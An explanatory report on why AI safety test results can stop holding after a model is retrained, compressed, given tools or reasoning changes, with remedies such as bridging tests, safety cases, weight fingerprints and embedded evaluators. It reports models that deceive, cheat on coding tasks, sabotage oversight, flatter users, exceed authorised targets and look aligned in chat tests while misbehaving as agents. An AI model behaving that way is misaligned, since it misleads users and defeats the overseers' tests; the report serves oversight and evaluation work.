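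Readers also learn little from a statement of which version was tested unless they know what the test involved. For GLM-4.6, the institute recorded that the final round used the released model, but it listed no biological or chemical tests that Z.ai had run.

Outside evaluators cannot always supply the missing information. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its summary. METR still published the unflattering finding about cheating, but readers cannot know whether OpenAI asked METR to remove anything.

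The difference is hardest to measure when a company sells a variant under nearly the same name as the model it tested. Mowshowitz complained in 2024 that OpenAI's system card did not cover o1 pro, a version that uses more computing for each answer. In 2026 OpenAI published a card for GPT-5.4 Thinking but not for GPT-5.4 Pro. Extra computing can help a model solve harder problems, so tests of the standard version may understate what the Pro version can do. OpenAI's card gives no figures for estimating the difference.

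## Why can a small change to an AI model undo an earlier safety result?

A safety test shows how a model behaved with a particular set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), instructions and surrounding software. Developers can change any of these after the test, and a change meant to improve one behaviour can alter others. In experiments, training a model on a few thousand examples of bad car-repair advice made it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in its tests, but began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions.

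### What can change after a test

A safety result may concern a model's ability to do something dangerous, its willingness to do it, or the protection outside safeguards provide. Two models with the same ability can differ widely in willingness. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and o1 each correctly answered 70 to 75% of a set of hazardous chemistry questions. When the researchers turned the questions into openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%.

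*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists the changes that a provider can make to a model already on sale. The provider can also make most of them between a safety test and a release.

| What changes | Example | What it mainly alters |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | More training on users' ratings | Willingness, sometimes ability |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | A new line against flattery | Willingness |
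| Tools and surrounding software | Access to a chemistry database | Ability, but often willingness too |
| Reasoning budget (how long the model may work before it answers) | Reasoning switched off to save money | Ability, but sometimes willingness too |
| Safeguards | A classifier that blocks questions about weapons | Protection |
| Numerical compression | Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | Nothing by design, but sometimes willingness |

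The side effects in the last column are easy to miss. An evaluator who hears that the developer has only added a tool might repeat the capability tests but not the refusal tests, assuming that the model still refuses what it refused before.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code and found that it also expressed a wish to harm people when asked about unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment.

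Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. Only the copies trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and a person checking the data is more likely to miss the subtle errors.

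The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The researchers gave higher scores to inaccurate answers but never showed the model an example of a bad one.

Wang and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity and found a pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", that grew stronger in the misaligned copies. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening it in the misaligned copies suppressed the problem. Training on bad advice therefore seems to strengthen a character that the model had already learned from its original training data, which would explain why so little new data can affect its behavior on so many subjects. After the insecure-code training, only about 200 harmless examples were needed to remove the misalignment.

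Other models are less susceptible. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on 5,400 examples of secure or insecure code, running each experiment twice with different random settings. They then had the models complete 240 unfinished sentences. For one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code had the speaker end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code had the speaker go after the person with a gun. The effect replicated in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models showed it in both runs.

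Both of those models had more than 200 billion weights, and Schreiber and Goldstein concluded that larger models were more at risk. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports no clear link with size across eight models and thirteen sets of training data, so a developer would be unwise to assume that its model's size protects it from the effect.

In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of about 40 and was still as well aligned as the version trained on secure code. After that, its behaviour worsened sharply. An early reviewer would have been right to pass the step-8 checkpoint, but that finding would have been wrong for the model at the end of the run.

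These experiments used deliberately bad data, such as 6,000 wrong answers about health, that no sensible developer would use to train a product. More ordinary training has shown milder effects. Wang and colleagues found that a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks deceived more and sabotaged oversight more, but did not become broadly misaligned. *SafeTune* (2026) describes studies in which training on ordinary instructions, with no harmful examples, made several families of open models comply more often with harmful requests.

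Inspecting the training data does not always reveal a problem. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write lists of numbers, then removed every list containing a number with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining lists could still make it misaligned.

### Changes without further training

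A developer can change how a model behaves without retraining it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that was subtly harmful. He then tested each copy with its reasoning switched on and off. One test used 30 questions, each worded six ways, to see whether the model would turn down power or resources it did not need. The table compares each copy with one trained only on correct medical advice.

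| Harmful share of training data | Fall in answers declining extra power, reasoning on | Same, reasoning off | Harmful medical advice, reasoning on | Same, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 points | 5 points | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 1 point | 15 points | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | 1 point | 30 points | 2% | 42% |
| 100% | 12 points | 43 points | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the copy trained on 75% harmful advice was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice. Turning reasoning off made its result 30 points worse, without any change to its weights. A few hundred tokens (word fragments) of reasoning had been enough to hide most of the damage. Kaplan studied small models that he had damaged on purpose, so the effect may differ in size in commercial models. But companies shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and a model that passed its tests at the default setting may then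 behave quite differently.

Tools can have a similar effect. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, first directly and then through five research programs that supply a model with instructions and scientific tools. They made each request three times and counted it as a failure if any answer was harmful. GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of the requests when asked directly, 20% through ChemToolAgent, 24% through Biomni and 72% through DrugAgent, although its weights were the same throughout.

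With these plainly worded requests, the other two programs made little difference to GPT-5.2, and none of the five raised the failure rate of the newer GPT-6-Luna. But when the researchers used an automated attack that kept rewording the requests based on the model's answers, GPT-6-Luna's failure rate rose from 2% on its own to between 8% and 30% inside the five programs. An evaluator therefore cannot predict the result from the model or the program alone. Lee and colleagues used AI judges, and they do not yet know which part of each program was responsible. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the change in refusals appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone asks the model to use it, so a very small change may be enough.

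Compression is the change developers are most likely to regard as harmless. Storing each weight in 4 bits, which allows only 16 possible values, makes a model cheaper to run and often reduces its accuracy only slightly. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that two of five models became substantially less likely to refuse harmful medical requests at 4 bits. One of the two, Qwen2.5-7B, had lost less accuracy on medical questions than any other model in the study.

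Compressing a model may undo its safety training, possibly because the training changes many weights only slightly. If training raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.53 and the compressed file can store only tenths, the weight is rounded back to 0.5. This would fit a result cited in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025), in which compression restored up to 83% of the sensitive information that earlier training had made models "unlearn". But the evidence is mixed. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites work in which moderate compression made models harder to jailbreak.

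### How much successive versions differ

Researchers outside the companies usually cannot see what changed between two commercial versions, but they can give both the same test. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would try to talk a simulated user into beliefs and acts that included serious crimes. They ran the test on three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro released between March and June 2025. The May preview attempted persuasion on extreme topics very often. In the June release, the rate was about 50 percentage points lower for physical violence and for the sexual assault of minors.

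The researchers had told Google about the problem in the meantime, so the review seems to have worked, but the improvement did not carry over to the next generation. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), the same group found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade, while compliance on extreme topics had fallen to nearly zero in newer GPT and Claude models.

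Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, also found that a newer model can be more or less safe than its predecessor. They gave two generations of four model families 726 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The newer GPT and Claude models gave harmful answers more often than their predecessors and refused outright less often. Mistral's newer Pixtral model improved, and Alibaba's Qwen hardly changed.

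A model can also change while its name stays the same. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held long conversations with OpenAI's "gpt-5-chat-latest" in which a simulated user showed signs of delusion or believed in conspiracies. In October 2025 the model's good responses, such as disagreeing or suggesting help, far outnumbered bad ones, such as encouraging the delusion. An earlier test under the same name, in August, had found about ten times as many bad responses as good. The comparison covers only 14 opening prompts. Customers can infer from the word "latest" that the model will change, but not when or how. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found none that published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model on sale was the one in its safety documents.

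However, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusal behaviour is fairly stable within a family of models. For example, the rate of harmful compliance on a test of hateful language stayed below 0.12% from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B. An early result may therefore be a reasonable guide to how a successor generally behaves, particularly if the developer keeps its training methods, but it is a poor guide to a specific behaviour that the developer has since worked on. In OpenAI's own measurements on one difficult test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorised target in 48% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

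### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a small update going wrong is one that OpenAI made to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The company had expected the update to be fairly subtle, and it explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Reward signals are scores that determine which answers reinforcement learning encourages. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which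 had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

OpenAI had several kinds of evidence before the release:

- Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good.
- A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it.
- The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests tracked sycophancy.
- Some of the company's expert testers thought that the model felt slightly off.

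OpenAI went with its measurements over its testers' unease, beginning the release on Thursday 24 April and finishing it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, which reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI had tested the version it released, but the tests did not cover the behaviour that changed, so repeating every earlier test would not have helped. The trial with users was especially weak evidence because, much like the new reward signal, it measured whether people liked the answers. A model that had learned to please users too well would be expected to pass that trial.

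Checking each change separately can miss how the changes interact, as happened with the two main changes to MCAS. OpenAI evaluated the combined model but did not test for sycophancy, which the combination had produced. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch.

### How many trials would reveal a change?

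When Boeing extended MCAS, its engineers changed the limit in a document from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Anyone with both versions could have seen the difference without flying the aircraft. Evaluators can compare versions of an AI model's system prompt and list of tools in the same way, but the model's weights don't state how likely it is to deceive a user. Someone who compared two versions of the weights might find billions of small differences and still not know what the model would do. Evaluators usually have to measure a change in the model's tendencies by asking it many questions and counting the answers.

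Suppose an evaluator sends 300 harmful requests to the reviewed version and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate were 1%, the probability of such a clean result would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

The evaluator can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1% for requests like those in the test. By itself, the result gives no information about the final version, which may have a different rate.

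If the final version also had no failures in the same 300 trials, that would establish the same limit for that version, but it would not show that the two versions are equally safe. If further training had raised the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, the final version would still have a 41% chance of no failures in 300 trials. Over a million such requests, it would give about 2,000 more harmful answers than the reviewed version.

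Detecting a change takes many more trials than setting a limit. Researchers commonly design a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The smallest difference it can then detect is about 2.8 standard errors, the rule that Kaplan uses. (A standard error measures how much a result varies by chance.) To detect a rise from 1% to 2%, the number of trials needed on each version is:

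2.8² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% takes about 7,700 test questions. A computer can easily ask and mark thousands of short questions. Testing at this scale is much harder if the model has to spend hours on each task or a biologist has to read every answer.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Fifty questions in six wordings each make 300 trials but provide less evidence than 300 different questions, so Kaplan counts questions instead of wordings. With his set of 35 harmful requests, he could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 percentage points. Evaluators often need fewer trials if they give both versions the same questions and compare the answers one by one.

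An overall score can miss a change that affects only some behaviours. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the average across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although the model had become clearly more self-interested. Readers of a system card also need to know how many trials the developer ran. Fortune (2026) quoted the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that the GPT-6 Astra card did not even give the number of items in its internal test of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Without that number, an outsider cannot work out how large an error the test could have missed.

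Evaluators may eventually be able to detect some changes by examining a model's internal workings. The toxic persona pattern distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, and sometimes revealed the problem before Wang and colleagues' behavioural tests did. Kaplan's internal readings also rose steadily with the share of harmful training data, even when the model's reasoning kept it from giving harmful answers. Examining a model this way is the closest AI equivalent to finding the new limit in Boeing's document, but outside evaluators of commercial models seldom have the access it requires.

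### Choosing among many snapshots

Developers often run the same tests on many checkpoints. If one fails, they can train the model further, test it again and release a checkpoint that passes. This is a sensible way to fix faults, but it makes the passing result weaker evidence of how the model behaves outside the tests.

Part of the problem is luck, as with the hospital alarm software that a company could keep retraining until a version passed. Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and tests each one 300 times. Each checkpoint has a 4.9% chance of showing no failures. If the results are independent, there is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.951¹⁰) that at least one checkpoint will show no failures and so appear to have a failure rate below 1%, although every true rate is 1%. The chance would be lower if the checkpoints tended to fail on the same questions,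 as nearby checkpoints from one training run probably would.

A more serious problem arises when developers use failed tests to decide what to train next, because the model may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble the tests. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more generally. After safety training on chat conversations, the model looked aligned in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks on its own. A developer who released it because it passed the chat tests would have been badly misled.

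Developers have some good answers to this objection. Their testers work through a fixed list but also invent new ways to make each version misbehave. Testing many checkpoints can also help, since a model that was learning to hide bad behaviour might well show it at an earlier stage. OpenAI also checks that new models resist the jailbreaks it found in previous rounds, which helps keep old faults from returning. But a developer that stops as soon as its testers find nothing serious is still selecting a model that passes, even though the test is harder.

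The best remedy is to hold some tests back. The developer uses one set of questions to choose a checkpoint, then tests that checkpoint once on a fresh set. In the example above, a checkpoint that had passed by luck would have only a 4.9% chance of passing another 300 trials without a failure. The protection weakens if the developer trains the model further after a failure and reuses the same held-back questions.

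Outside evaluators can make safety results more credible by writing tests that the developer never sees. But when they find a fault, the developer needs the details to fix it, and can then train the model to pass those tests. For example, SecureBio told OpenAI about the DNA-screening weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra, and the updated model then got a perfect score. That score was better evidence that OpenAI had fixed this weakness than that the model would refuse other kinds of dangerous request.

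New questions also have to cover the kinds of task on which the model might misbehave. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, more chat questions, even secret ones, would probably not have revealed the model's misbehavior. An evaluator would have had to test it on agentic tasks.

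## How could an AI safety review be tied to the released model?

A developer could rerun every safety test on the exact model it plans to release, but the tests can take weeks and may have to start again if the model changes. Methods that take less work include short comparison tests, safety margins, written lists of assumptions and digital fingerprints of the model's weights. Under the European Union's code of practice, a developer that makes an important change to a model must reassess the model's risks before offering the new version. California's law, and a New York law due to take effect in January 2027, mainly require a new report. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, where they might notice changes to a model before its release.

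### An example: a model that improves after its tests

Suppose an outside evaluator finishes testing a checkpoint on 1 June, and the developer plans to release the model on 22 June. The checkpoint completes 30% of a set of computer-intrusion tasks. The developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that completes 50% or more, so it decides that this one does not need them.

From 2 to 15 June, the developer trains the model further on programming tasks. This also makes it better at breaking into computers, and it could now complete 55% of the intrusion tasks. A full round of tests takes 15 days, the time METR had to test OpenAI's o3 in 2025.

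| Method | Who would notice | When | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retest of the release candidate | The evaluator | By 30 June | At least eight days late |
| Bridging test | Whoever runs it | 16 June | At least nine days late, because a full retest follows |
| Safety margin | Nobody | Never | On time |
| Safety case | The engineer planning the extra training | 2 June | Depends on what the developer does next |
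| Fingerprint | Anyone who compares the two versions | 22 June at the latest | None, unless a match is a condition of release |
| Embedded evaluators | An evaluator following that training run | Between 2 and 15 June | None, unless the developer acts |

### Repeating every test on the release candidate

The developer stops changing the model, hands the release candidate to the evaluator and waits for the results. The evaluator tests the version that users will get, so nobody has to argue that two versions are alike. In the example, the evaluator finds the 55% success rate by 30 June, and the developer then needs more time to add the safeguards.

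Developers object that full retesting delays releases and discourages late safety fixes. The second objection is stronger. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 further after Apollo Research warned about an early version, and OpenAI tightened GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals after SecureBio found a weakness. If every fix restarted a 15-day test, three fixes in a row would add 45 days, and a team with a deadline might leave a moderate fault unfixed.

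But this is a reason to match the retest to the change. Tightening a filter that blocks dangerous requests should need a much smaller retest than two weeks of training on programming would. Retesting can also be fairly quick, as SecureBio's week with the updated GPT-6.2 Astra showed. The developer could also shorten the delay by finishing the training that adds ability before the last weeks, and leaving those weeks for tests and small repairs.

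If the release date cannot move, the evaluator in the example would have six days for a full retest that takes 15. The evaluator might learn less from rushing through tests of the final model than from taking enough time to test a slightly older one.

Some dangers also arise before a release candidate exists. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that companies use models internally long before selling them, and that a misaligned model could try to corrupt its successor during that time. It argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

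### Bridging tests

Bridging tests are a smaller set of tests that check whether results from the reviewed version still hold for the final one. Drug regulators use a similar idea when a manufacturer changes how it makes a biological medicine. The company compares the medicine made before and after the change, and may not need new trials in patients if the two are close enough.

For an AI model, the evaluator sets a threshold in advance and runs the same tasks on both versions. Suppose it runs 100 of the intrusion tasks on each version, which takes a day, and does a full retest if the success rate rises by more than 10 percentage points. A true rise from 30% to 55% would have about a 99% chance of triggering the retest. If the model had not improved, there would still be about a 6% chance of a false alarm.

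In the example, the bridging test only adds a day, because the full retest has to follow. It saves time on the releases where little has changed. If one release in five has a gain this large and the others have none, the average testing time per release is:

1 + 15 × (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.06) ≈ 4.7 days

A full retest of every release would take 15.

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, automated tests similarly come first, and a result above a preset level leads to a deeper investigation. Outside evaluators have also done something close to a bridging test. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page describes a July 2026 assessment that tested for deception and sabotage, comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with pre-release checkpoints.

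A small test's main weakness is that it covers few behaviours. A bridging test of chemistry questions would miss the June gain in hacking, just as OpenAI's release tests missed GPT-4o's flattery. Gains that each stay below the threshold can add up, as small design changes do, so each new version should be compared with the last one that went through the full tests.

The threshold also has to be written down before anyone sees the score. OpenAI determined that its earlier results still applied to o1, but it gave no figure that would have changed that conclusion.

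### Safety margins

With a safety margin, the developer treats a model as dangerous before it actually reaches the dangerous level, to allow for improvement after the test. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its 2023 rules for handling dangerous abilities, worked this way. The company planned to test a model each time its effective compute rose fourfold. (Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods.) It aimed for tests that would give a warning while a model was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level. A model that passed would then still be short of that level at the next test, by a factor of:

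6 / 4 = 1.5

This arithmetic suits the long first stage of training, when ability rises fairly predictably with computing power, better than it suits post-training, which can add a lot of ability in a short time with little computing power. To allow for this, Anthropic also planned tests every three months. In October 2024 it changed the rule to require a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. Two weeks of extra training in June would not normally have triggered new tests under either version.

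In the example, whether a margin works depends on its size. If the developer sets the threshold for adding safeguards at 35% instead of 50%, the checkpoint still passes at 30%, and the model goes on sale at 55% without them. With a threshold of 25%, the checkpoint fails on 1 June and the developer adds the safeguards before the extra training begins, though nobody notices the gain from that training in either case.

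A large margin can lead to needless restrictions because it also applies to models that don't improve after testing. For example, a developer might have to restrict a model's help with legitimate security work to guard against a gain that never happens. The developer could choose a sensible margin by measuring how much its earlier models gained between testing and release, though past gains would be a poor guide after a change in training methods.

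With a margin, evaluators can take their time testing a near-final model and don't need to retest it after small late changes. This is reasonable when the first score is far below the danger level, but much harder to defend when the score is close to it, or when "near-final" means a model that has had nearly all its initial training but only two-thirds of its post-training.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a product is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. British nuclear operators have written them for decades. For drift, the useful part is the list of assumptions. The developer in the example might write:

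- Training after 1 June covers only style, formatting and refusals.
- Users cannot connect the model to tools that the evaluator did not test.
- The filter for intrusion requests stays switched on.

The programming training breaks the first assumption on 2 June, before anyone has run a new test. This method can give the earliest warning because the engineer only has to compare a plan with a document. A change that breaks none of the assumptions can go ahead without delay, so the method does little to discourage late fixes.

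Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. In its work at OpenAI, Apollo is to examine four such claims, including that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers. Apollo can confirm this only for the training it has examined, so the claim would need to be checked again after further training.

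A reviewer can also tie an opinion to one version of a document. METR (2026) did this when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. It issued an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, and promised another if the public version contained further changes that materially affected its opinion. METR also listed the differences between its two reviews. NRC staff did much the same when they named the revision of NuScale's application on which they based each finding.

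A safety case takes specialists a long time to write, and it fails if its assumptions are vague or incomplete. If the developer had written "only minor post-training after 1 June", the engineer could have decided that two weeks of programming practice was minor. Some assumptions are also hard to think of. Before research showed what training a model on bad car-repair advice could do, few people would have thought to rule it out. Someone also has to reread the assumptions when the design changes. Doing so might have led Boeing to question its four-second assumption about pilots.

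### Fingerprints and secure hardware

A cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one weight in a model produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. The hash reveals practically nothing about the weights, so a developer can publish it without giving away the model.

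If a developer lets anyone download its model, checking the match is simple. The evaluator publishes the fingerprint of the file it tested, and users calculate the fingerprint of the file they downloaded. Most leading models run only on the developer's servers, which makes the check harder:

1. During the tests, a secure chip calculates the fingerprint of the weights in its memory and signs the result with a key that the chip's manufacturer built in.
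2. The evaluator publishes the signed fingerprint with its report.
3. After release, the chips serving customers do the same calculation and sign their results.
4. A customer or auditor checks the signatures and compares the two fingerprints.

This process is called attestation. The calculation costs little to run. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, or two terabytes in total, it would take about 17 minutes on a processor that handles two gigabytes a second. Adapting a company's servers to run everything on secure hardware would cost far more than the calculation.

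Under this scheme, anyone could see on 22 June that the released weights were not the ones the evaluator had tested. If the developer also had to register its release candidate, the evaluator would know by 16 June. But a mismatch doesn't show whether the model became better at hacking, better at refusing or just smaller. Even a compressed copy that behaves identically has a different fingerprint.

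A matching fingerprint of a model's weights can mislead people more than a mismatch, because identical weights may run with different prompts, tools or safeguards. The fingerprints would have matched when DrugAgent made GPT-5.2 far more likely to answer harmful chemistry requests, and when GPT-6.2 Astra went from refusing almost nothing to refusing everything on one of SecureBio's tests.

The developer could fingerprint the whole set-up, including its standing instructions, tools and filters. But these may change every week, and an urgent improvement to a filter would break the match just as a dangerous change would. Customers who build products on the model also add their own instructions and tools, which the developer's fingerprint would not cover.

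A signature from one server also doesn't reveal what the others are running. A company could show auditors the approved model and serve some customers a different one, unless every customer's software required a signature. The hardware is also vulnerable. In 2025 academic researchers extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machines, which a company has to its own servers.

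### What the law requires when a model changes

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Examples include a material change in the model's abilities through further post-training, access to more tools or a larger reasoning budget. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before offering the changed model.

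California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially", but a large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a report. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part.

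New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to follow California's law closely. The version they first passed would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended version does not.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that count | Those that materially undermine the case for accepting the risks | Substantial changes, as the developer's own framework defines them | Much the same as California |
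| New tests | Yes, within a full risk assessment | Only if the developer's framework calls for them | Much the same as California |
| New paperwork | Updated report to the EU's AI Office | New public report | New public report |
| Deadline for a deliberate change | Before offering it | By the time of release | By the time of release |

The EU code comes closest to requiring a retest, and it covers changes to tools as well as weights. But like section 105 in aviation, it relies on the company to recognise that a change is material.

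*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The approach has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. It leaves companies a lot of freedom when they modify a model. If a company's framework sets a high bar for what counts as a "substantial" change, the company can release many updates without a report. It must still follow its published framework, though, and not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

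The June model is new, so both approaches apply when the developer releases it. Under SB 53, the developer could publish an accurate summary of the tests on the 1 June checkpoint, and the law does not expressly require those tests to use the final weights. Under the EU code, the developer must complete a full assessment before release. If it knew about the jump from 30% to 55%, it would struggle to argue that its case still held.

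If the developer had released the 1 June version and added the programming training a month later as an update, the EU code would have required an assessment before customers got it. In California, whether an assessment was required would have depended on the company's own definition of a substantial change.

### Would evaluators inside the company see the change?

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. Evaluators would see that evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє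 незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

People with this access could well notice the June gain. Developers often test checkpoints during training, and a researcher who could read the results might see the intrusion score rise before the release candidate existed. But six people cannot follow everything in a large company. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks, so a gain in hacking skill might never come up.

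Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR could probably report that the released model was better at hacking than the tested one, but might not be able to explain fully why.

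METR had less freedom in its November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers had to trust its judgement without seeing most of that evidence.

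OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors. Apollo and Transluce test models for problems such as deception, and Goodfire studies models' internal workings. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

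METR has the best chance of seeing a model change, because it will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. According to OpenAI's description in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can sample checkpoints from the run and read monitoring records. METR would not have been looking at the June training if it had been part of a different run.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI agreed to provide selected checkpoints and records of how it had intervened in training, which could show that a model changed and why. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that the model had become much better at hacking since its tests,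 Apollo would need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence before it could tell the public.

Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can publish results only for released models, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. If an unreleased checkpoint counts as an internal model, Transluce could find that the checkpoint differed from the released version but publish only the released version's score. OpenAI can also request redactions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, and Transluce can report publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused.

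Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay is sensible for a weakness that criminals could exploit. For a model about to go on sale, it means customers may learn of a change only after they have started using the model.

None of these evaluators can stop a release. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR was understaffed and had close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. The last objection is hard to answer while companies can choose whether to give evaluators access. Embedded evaluators can still be useful, though, because a company that ignored a warning about the June model would know that METR might publish the warning.

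An alternative is to review each company at intervals instead of reviewing each model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during one month, and each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. This kind of review catches dangers in models that never go on sale. But if a model changes the week after a review closes, the change isn't examined until the next review.

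### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require much of this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and a managed pace for the whole industry. He argues that no one should rely on self-regulation alone, since a single company that doesn't comply could put the public at risk.

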